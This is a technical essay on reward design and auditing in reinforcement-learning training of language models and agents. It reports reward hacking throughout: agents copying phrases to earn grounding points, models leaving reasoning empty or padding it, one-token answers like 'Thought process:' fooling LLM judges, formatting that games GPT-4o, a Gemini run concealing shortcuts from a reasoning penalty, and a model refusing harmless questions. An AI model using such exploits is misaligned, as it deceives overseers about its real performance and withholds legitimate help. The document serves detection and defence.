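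*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to use tools safely. It scores each finished run from −1 to 1 with a rubric, a list of checks on tool choice, arguments, the final response and helpfulness. A run that never reaches its stop condition gets a fixed penalty of −0.5 instead of a rubric score, because the rubric can't reliably judge an incomplete run. A finished run whose final response has an empty reasoning section loses 0.6.

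| Run | Rubric score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, with reasoning | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Finished, no reasoning | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Never finished | none | −0.5 |
| Finished, no reasoning | 0 | −0.6 |
| Finished, with reasoning | −0.8 | −0.8 |

An unfinished run scores higher than a finished run whose rubric score is below −0.5, or below 0.1 if the finished run is missing its reasoning. This may be sensible for harmful requests, since running out of tokens usually does less damage than carrying out the request. But if every finished run in a group is unsafe enough to score below −0.5, the update favours the unfinished run.

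Harmful requests made up 2,000 of the 2,353 training tasks. In a validation sample, the rubric scores for these requests averaged about −0.30, so a run that never finished would have scored only 0.2 below that average.

The penalty for empty reasoning is meant to stop the model from leaving out its reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety constraints, which Loye and colleagues suggest it may do. Their ablations removed parts of the rubric but neither of these penalties, so it isn't known whether the model would have done this without the penalty. The model can also avoid the penalty by writing a single word of reasoning.

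One of Loye and colleagues' comparison methods used the same −0.5 penalty for unfinished runs, but replaced the rubric with a safety model that gave 1 or −1. GLM-4.7-Flash trained this way scored 0 on a function-calling benchmark, and most of its outputs repeated text or contained no tool calls. Training failed with all three random seeds. The same model scored 71.0% with the full RUBAS reward, so the −0.5 penalty alone can't explain the failure. Loye and colleagues attribute it to the coarse safety score, although the same method worked on two Qwen models.

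### When a budget penalty rewards quitting

Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, tested how penalties affect the decision to stop. They trained a small controller model to direct a second model, whose parameters stayed fixed. Before each reasoning step, the controller chooses what the second model should do, such as check its work, try another approach or conclude. The user sets a token budget, and the controller's input includes how much is left.

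If the reward penalises only overspending, the controller can avoid the penalty by quitting problems it hasn't solved. Xia and colleagues therefore also penalise wrong answers that leave part of the budget unused:

- right answer: 1 − 0.5 × share of budget overspent
- wrong answer: −0.5 × share of budget overspent or left unused

(They also allow a margin of 10% around the budget, which the following example ignores.)

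Suppose the controller has used half its budget without solving the problem. If it continues, it will exceed the budget by 40% and reach the right answer with probability *p*, for an expected reward of *p* − 0.2. If the reward penalises only exceeding the budget, quitting earns 0, so continuing is better only when *p* is above 0.2. With both penalties, quitting earns −0.25, so continuing is better even if *p* is 0. The second penalty prevents early quitting, but it also encourages the controller to waste tokens on hopeless problems.

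The next table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model as the reasoner. The average number of tokens used is in brackets.

| Token budget | Before reinforcement learning | Both penalties | Overspending penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,499 | 31.3% (3,248) | 29.3% (3,366) | 31.3% (3,033) |
| 4,998 | 38.0% (5,403) | 42.7% (5,451) | 38.0% (4,549) |
| 7,498 | 52.0% (7,238) | 51.3% (6,711) | 42.7% (5,463) |
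| 9,997 | 56.7% (8,693) | 60.0% (8,200) | 46.7% (5,550) |
| 12,497 | 59.3% (10,174) | 58.0% (10,012) | 42.0% (5,814) |

With only the overspending penalty, token use levelled off at about 5,500 even when the budget was more than twice that, and accuracy at the three largest budgets was 9 to 17 points lower than before reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that the failure is real, though the averages don't show whether the controller quit mainly on unsolved problems. The test used only one reasoner and 30 problems, so the 13-point difference between the two rewards at a budget of 9,997 is about four problems.

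### Partial credit for unfinished tasks

A designer can also reward progress on a task that the agent doesn't complete. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents whose tools sometimes failed. In some tasks the agent could retry, in others it had to switch to another tool, and in the rest no available tool could complete the task.

A completed task earns up to 1. An unfinished one earns up to 0.3, in proportion to the share of required actions that the agent took. For example, an agent that took three of five required actions earns 0.18. Without this partial credit, 38% of the training tasks had no variation in reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from them. That figure alone doesn't show how much the partial credit improved the agents.

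Inefficient runs earn less reward. A completed run loses 2% of its reward for each step beyond 12, up to 70%, so even the slowest completed run without repeated calls scores at least as much as any unfinished one. Four or more identical calls reduce the reward to 0. Agents can still retry after random failures, which affect the same tool at most twice in a row.

The repetition penalty alone didn't keep training stable. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty for diverging from a reference model, training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations, with a repetition rate above 80%. Once nearly every run scores 0, the repetition penalty presumably has no further effect.

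They deliberately gave no reward for stopping when a task was impossible, because such a reward might encourage agents to give up too early on tasks they could complete. They were concerned about this but had not observed it. Without this reward, an agent that stops at the right time on an impossible task can score the same as one that keeps trying different tools. The training prompt included instructions on when to stop, and the paper doesn't claim that agents learned this from the reward.

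When tested without those instructions, the trained 4-billion-parameter model completed 26.4% of new retail tasks with failing tools, up from 20.1% before training. With working tools, it completed 64.5%, compared with 64.3% before training, so there was no sign that it had started to abandon ordinary tasks.

### Verma's search agent

Verma's search agent shows what can happen when an agent has several ways to earn points without being right. Its reward had five terms.

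| Term | Effect on reward | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | adds 0 to 1 | word overlap between the answer and the reference |
| Grounding | adds | overlap between the answer and the retrieved text |
| Cost | subtracts | number of tool calls and turns |
| Redundancy | subtracts | similar or repeated queries |
| Action validity | subtracts | malformed tool calls |

Verma first combined the terms in a weighted sum, so a wrong answer could still earn points for grounding and avoid the penalties. At step 500, the agent answered an average of 26.8% of held-out questions exactly correctly. By step 1,000 this had fallen to 19.9%, although the training score had risen to about 0.50. Outputs then grew until they hit the length limit, and training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, so the limit wasn't the underlying cause.

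The logged figures suggest that the agent learned to search about once per question and copy a phrase from the results. At step 1,000 it made only about one query per question, while its grounding score was about 88%. A single search keeps the cost and redundancy penalties low, and a copied phrase earns grounding points even if it is the wrong one. Verma's explanation is different: the agent learned to search a lot and produce answers that looked well supported.

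Verma then used a gate to make the other four terms depend on correctness:

total = correctness + gate × (grounding − cost − redundancy − invalid actions)

Each term in the brackets has its own weight. The gate equals the correctness score multiplied by the sigmoid of that score. The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, about 0.31 for a correctness score of 0.5 and about 0.73 for a perfect answer.

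The next table compares the two rewards for a thorough search and a copied answer. The numbers are invented. Grounding has a weight of 0.5, there are no penalties, and each answer is either right or wrong, with no partial credit.

| Strategy | Right answers | Grounding | Plain sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search thoroughly | 30% | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Copy from the first result | 20% | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

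The plain sum favours copying, while the gated reward favours the strategy with more right answers.

Verma argues that the gate should be smooth so that the reward is differentiable. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO don't need this, because they use the reward only as a number. A more convincing advantage is that a partly correct answer opens the gate partway, so good search behaviour still counts a little. Verma warns that a smooth gate doesn't solve the cold-start problem if nearly every answer is completely wrong.

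The gate also cancels penalties when the answer is wrong, so a completely wrong run scores 0 whether it made one clean search or 10 malformed calls. An agent that still struggles with tool syntax would learn little about it from failed runs. Leaving the action-validity penalty outside the gate would fix this but could encourage the agent to make fewer calls. Verma's ablations don't include this arrangement.

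### What Verma's ablations show

Verma ran four tests of the reward's structure and the training method, and describes the results in words, without scores.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | collapsed with excessive tool calls; stopped at about step 600 |
| Plain sum with no gate | survived, but performance was worse and declined |
| Gated reward without Clip-Cov | survived, but was erratic and got worse on multi-step questions |
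| Fixed gate instead of one that varies with correctness | worst of the four |

The Clip-Cov technique helps keep the policy's outputs varied during training. The collapse with correctness alone suggests that the other terms were useful, probably because they limited the number of tool calls. The plain sum did worse than the gated reward but didn't collapse this time, so the missing gate can't fully explain the original collapse. Verma concludes that gating improves the quality of training but isn't needed to prevent collapse. It is also unclear why the fixed gate ranks below a run that collapsed.

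Tests of the individual terms are less complete. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost penalty at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not started. The list doesn't include a run without the action-validity penalty, which is the closest of the five terms to a format reward. The comparison by Wang and colleagues is much better evidence on penalties for malformed calls.

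## Detecting empty, padded and hedged answers

Verma's search agent kept gaining reward while its accuracy on held-out questions fell. A team can't detect that kind of failure from the reward curve alone. The five-step audit below starts with logs the team already has and ends with new training runs.

### Compare the reward terms with an outside measure

The first step is to log each reward term separately, before weighting, because different changes in behaviour can produce the same total. Suppose correctness is worth 1 and format 0.2, and the average total rises from 0.24 to 0.38. Accuracy may have risen from 20% to 34% while format compliance stayed at 20%, or accuracy may have stayed at 20% while compliance rose from 20% to 90%.

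Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer questions about charts and rewarded it only for format. The reward rose 4.7-fold, but accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

The second step is to plot accuracy on a measure that the reward doesn't use, such as a different extractor, a simple search for the reference answer, or human marking of a small sample. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) does this for every rollout. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model to explain decisions made under written rules, using deliberately flawed checking programs as the reward. An exact program scores the same outputs, which shows the gap between the two scores at every training step. Few projects have an exact program, but a slower measure on a few hundred outputs per checkpoint can also work.

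A model that has learned to exploit flaws in a judge or extractor will also do well on new questions if the same judge or extractor marks them, so new questions alone are not enough to detect the problem.

### Find out which outputs earn the points

Splitting the results by difficulty can reveal a collapse on hard problems that the average hides. If accuracy rises from 80% to 88% on the easier 70% of problems and falls from 10% to 2% on the rest, the average still improves from 59% to 62%. Sorting the problems by the untrained model's success rate keeps the groups the same throughout training. Each group needs its own figures for accuracy, format compliance, output length and abstention.

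The fourth step is to read the highest-scoring wrong rollouts, using the outside measure to decide which are wrong. Training reinforces these outputs by mistake. Fifty per checkpoint is a reasonable number, since a pattern present in 5% of such rollouts has about a 92% chance of appearing at least once. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which studies how training on one prompt affects reward hacking on others, recommends checking whether the model already gives the accepted wrong answers across different prompts. A stock answer that was common before training suggests that training amplified an existing habit.

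Yao and colleagues quantify this comparison with the newly rewarded failure rate. They take only the outputs that earn more reward than the earlier model's output for the same prompt, and calculate the share that a stronger model classes as reward hacking. If this share is higher than the hacking rate among all outputs, the gains in reward come disproportionately from bad outputs. The rate doesn't show whether the earlier output was any better, so it also helps to count the cases in which the earlier output was right.

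### Rerun without the suspect term

The last step is to retrain without the suspect reward term, keeping everything else the same, and to repeat both versions with several random seeds. Only this step tests whether the term caused the behaviour.

*Steering RL Training*, which compares ways to prevent reward hacking in programming tasks, calls multiple seeds critical and used three per method. With one imperfect penalty, the model learned to cheat in one of the three runs. Three seeds can still miss a rare failure. A problem that appears in one run out of 16 will be absent from all three runs about 82% of the time.

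The evaluation also has to be large enough. Verma mentions a ranking from 36 samples that changed when the evaluation grew to 500.

### What each failure looks like

| Failure | Sign in the logs | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reasoning | The reasoning section shrinks while format compliance stays high | Count its words, and look for working in the answer section |
| Padded reasoning | Lengths bunch just above a reward threshold | Count repeated lines, and test how far the text compresses |
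| Empty or placeholder answer | One answer appears for more and more unrelated prompts | List the most common answers at each checkpoint |
| Trailing text | Truncation and the number of tokens after the answer rise | Measure from the first complete answer to the end marker |
| Several candidate answers | Accuracy rises only with a lenient extractor | Mark again with an extractor that accepts one answer |
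| Vague wording | Hedging phrases become more common, and judges disagree more | Have people label a sample as answers, hedges or abstentions |

A model may leave its reasoning section empty and still reason in its answer. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) tested a reward of 2 for a correct answer without separate reasoning and 1 for a correct answer with it. Responses classed as having no reasoning then grew much longer and often contained words typical of reasoning, apparently because the model had moved its reasoning into the answer. Counting words in the reasoning section alone would have missed this, and a single word there is enough to avoid RUBAS's penalty for empty reasoning.

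Padding is a risk wherever length or activity earns reward. *Chart-RVR* (2025) gives partial credit for reasoning of at least 100 tokens and full credit above a higher threshold, but no credit if the text contains a run of more than five line breaks. This stops one kind of filler, though a model could still pad by repeating a sentence. *FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tried a reward for each extra turn the model took to examine a video. The number of turns rose at first, then training collapsed and the reasoning became meaningless statements. This happened even when only correct runs earned the reward.

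Placeholder answers are easiest to spot when the correct answers vary widely. If a boxed 1 makes up 2% of answers before training and 30% afterwards, the model is probably using it as a placeholder. In multiple-choice questions, every letter is common, so each letter's frequency should be compared with its frequency in the answer key.

Trailing text may not lower a format score, as with Ring-Zero's garbled endings. Measuring trailing text from the first complete answer also catches a model that repeats its boxed answer until it reaches the length limit.

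A response that lists several candidate answers usually points to a lenient marking rule. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model trained to recognise emotions produced long answers full of emotion words. The scoring method ignored synonyms, so extra words were not penalised and raised the chance of a match. This matching rule was enough to produce the behaviour without a format or completion bonus. To counter it, the paper multiplies the reward by a length penalty. One version divides the number of words in the reference by the number in the answer, so a 12-word answer to a question with three reference words keeps a quarter of its reward.

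### Near-empty answers that judges accept

A language model used as a judge can accept an answer with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this after one of their training runs collapsed. Responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct even though it was given the question and the reference answer.

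They then submitted ten such responses, including punctuation marks and a single blank space, to a range of judges. None of the responses contains an answer, so every acceptance is an error. The table gives acceptance rates on a set of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | A colon | "Thought process:" | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.2% | 67.0% | 51.4% |
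| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7% | 11.7% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 28.9% | 10.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, a model that solves 40% of the questions would get more reward by answering every question with "Thought process:" than by trying to solve them. A format reward wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a box containing only a colon still has the correct format.

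Larger judges still accepted empty responses, and neither asking judges to reason first nor taking a majority vote reliably prevented this. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped a lot. Zhao and colleagues also trained new judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version accepted almost none of the empty responses and agreed with human markers about as well as before. The 32-billion-parameter version still accepted about 5% of responses that were just a full stop or a comma on one set of open-ended questions.

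These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about newer ones. A team can easily repeat the test before training by sending its own judge a few hundred questions with a blank, a colon and a stock opening as the answers.

### Su's case: a format that misled the judge

Response length revealed the problem in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, but a case from April 2026 was harder to detect. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs across four models and four reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA questions. GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer, and the response earned 1 if GPT-4o marked it correct and 0 otherwise. There was no separate format reward.

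For about 400 steps, this run looked like the others. Then its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps, as judged by GPT-4o. The model had never trained on SimpleQA, but GPT-4o graded those answers too.

Su checked whether the responses contained the reference answer or its main words. In a sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% of all responses passed this check. About 85% of the responses marked correct failed it. Before training, GPT-4o had marked 5.3% correct and 8.0% had passed the check, so the model's knowledge had not improved. The post's summary gives the 6.7% as a share of the responses marked correct, but its table shows that the figure covers all responses. The post also doesn't explain why this sample scored so far below the peak of the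 curve.

The writing had changed a great deal. On HotpotQA, 59% of the responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section. GPT-4o gave 95–97% of the responses the same mark in all five repeat markings, so judge noise wasn't the explanation.

To test whether the layout was responsible, Su had GPT-4o and then GPT-5 reformat the responses without changing the answers, and GPT-4o marked them again.

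| Model and test | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Before training, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Suspect run, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Suspect run, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting raised the untrained model's scores by 7 to 15 points. Su concludes that GPT-4o favours structured answers and that the suspect run's style was already close to the best for this judge. Three of the suspect run's four results fit this, but its 10-point gain on SimpleQA doesn't. The reformatting models may also have added correct facts, since both have more factual knowledge than Qwen3-4B. Running the reference check on the reformatted responses would settle this, but the post doesn't report such a check.

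Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one that asks only whether two answers mean the same thing, and hasn't seen the problem since. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because the problem was already rare. If one run in 16 goes wrong, another 16 runs will all look normal about 36% of the time.

The simple text search caught this failure. Logging each reward term separately wouldn't have caught it, because the run had only one term, and neither would testing on new questions marked by the same judge.

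### Penalising vague captions

A model can avoid errors by making fewer claims. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports this for detailed image captions. When a judge gave each caption a single overall score, the reward rose quickly and false claims became less common, but captions became much shorter and left out important facts more often.

ClaimDiff-RL instead has the judge list the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, then check each one against the image. The judge counts a hedge as an error if the image supports a definite claim. A further penalty applies to phrases such as "possibly" or "A or B":

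adjusted reward = reward × exp(−*c* × number of hedging phrases above a free allowance)

The allowance grows with the caption's length, so a caption can express some honest uncertainty without losing reward. If *c* were 0.2, a caption with five phrases over the allowance would keep 37% of its reward. A caption with no listed differences gets a neutral reward instead of the maximum, because a very short or noncommittal caption might give the judge nothing to compare.

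The resulting captions stayed longer and had a better balance between false claims and missing facts. But the main comparison is between whole reward designs, so it doesn't show how much the hedging penalty contributed. Penalizing a list of phrases may also lead the model to hedge with phrases that aren't on the list, so the audit needs human labels as well as a phrase count.

### When a penalty hides the behaviour

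Google found a similar problem with written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

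During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was excluded from scoring, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

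This was a penalty on the content of the reasoning, not a format reward, so it is no evidence that rewarding tags or a box makes a model conceal anything. But it does matter for auditors who want to penalise empty or evasive reasoning. If suspicious words become less frequent, that may mean only that the model has stopped writing them, so auditors should measure the behaviour in the final answer or in the agent's actions.

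### Do format and completion rewards cause hedging?

No published experiment seems to isolate a format bonus as the cause of hedged wording. None of the experiments with completion rewards described earlier counted hedged answers.

He et al. trained a video model that could request more frames before answering. When they added a format reward, the model quickly stopped making these requests. They explain that a direct answer, even a random one, was a safe way to earn the format reward, while each request risked a format error and a score of zero. The drop in requests fits this explanation but doesn't show how many answers were guesses. They removed the format reward, since a malformed request already ended the run and lost any chance of the correctness reward.

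The best evidence on empty answers also has a confounding factor. In another experiment, Yao and colleagues trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the structure of the response and strongly favoured refusing. The smallest model learned to refuse harmless questions too, and a stronger model classed 42.6% of its outputs as reward hacking. Adding a comparison with the reference answers reduced this to 25.5%. Because the first reward favoured refusals directly, we can't attribute the result to structure alone. In the June 2026 extractor comparison, accuracy collapsed under format reward alone, but the study didn't count empty answers.

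Over-cautious replies also appear without any format reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples from training with a learned reward model.

In principle, a format bonus shouldn't favour hedging by itself. If the check accepts both "26" and "26 or 16", both earn the same bonus, which cancels out when GRPO compares their rewards. A completion bonus could favour hedging, but only under some marking rules. Suppose a model gives one answer a 40% chance of being right and another 30%. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. Each cell shows the average reward without a completion bonus, then with a bonus of 0.2.

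| Response | Marker accepts a hedge if either answer is right | Marker counts a hedge as wrong | Marker gives a hedge 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The likelier answer | −0.2, 0 | −0.2, 0 | −0.2, 0 |
| Both answers | 0.4, 0.6 | −1, −0.8 | 0, 0.2 |
| "I don't know" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Hedging earns the most reward with the lenient marker, even without a bonus, but never when hedges count as wrong. The bonus changes the best choice only in the last column, where it breaks a tie between hedging and abstaining. This could happen if a grader labels hedges "not attempted" while the completion check counts any text as an answer. In a group with only hedges and abstentions, even a tiny bonus would then determine the whole update. A format check that rejects "I don't know" would have the same effect.

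An experiment could test this by training one model on short factual questions with and without a format bonus, with and without a completion bonus, and under each of the three marking rules. That makes 12 versions, or 60 runs with five seeds each. The versions with neither bonus are essential, because a correctness reward may encourage guessing by itself. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that it does and proposes a controlled training experiment as the next step.

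The starting model should already hedge in perhaps 5% of its outputs and abstain in another 5%, so that about 56% of groups of 16 contain at least one hedge that training can act on. The format check should accept single answers, hedges and abstentions. People would label a sample of outputs from each run as a single answer, a hedge, an abstention or empty, without knowing which version produced them. If the arithmetic is right, the completion bonus will increase hedging mainly where hedges score 0, and the format bonus will have little effect. If the format bonus increases hedging under all three marking rules, the arithmetic leaves something out.
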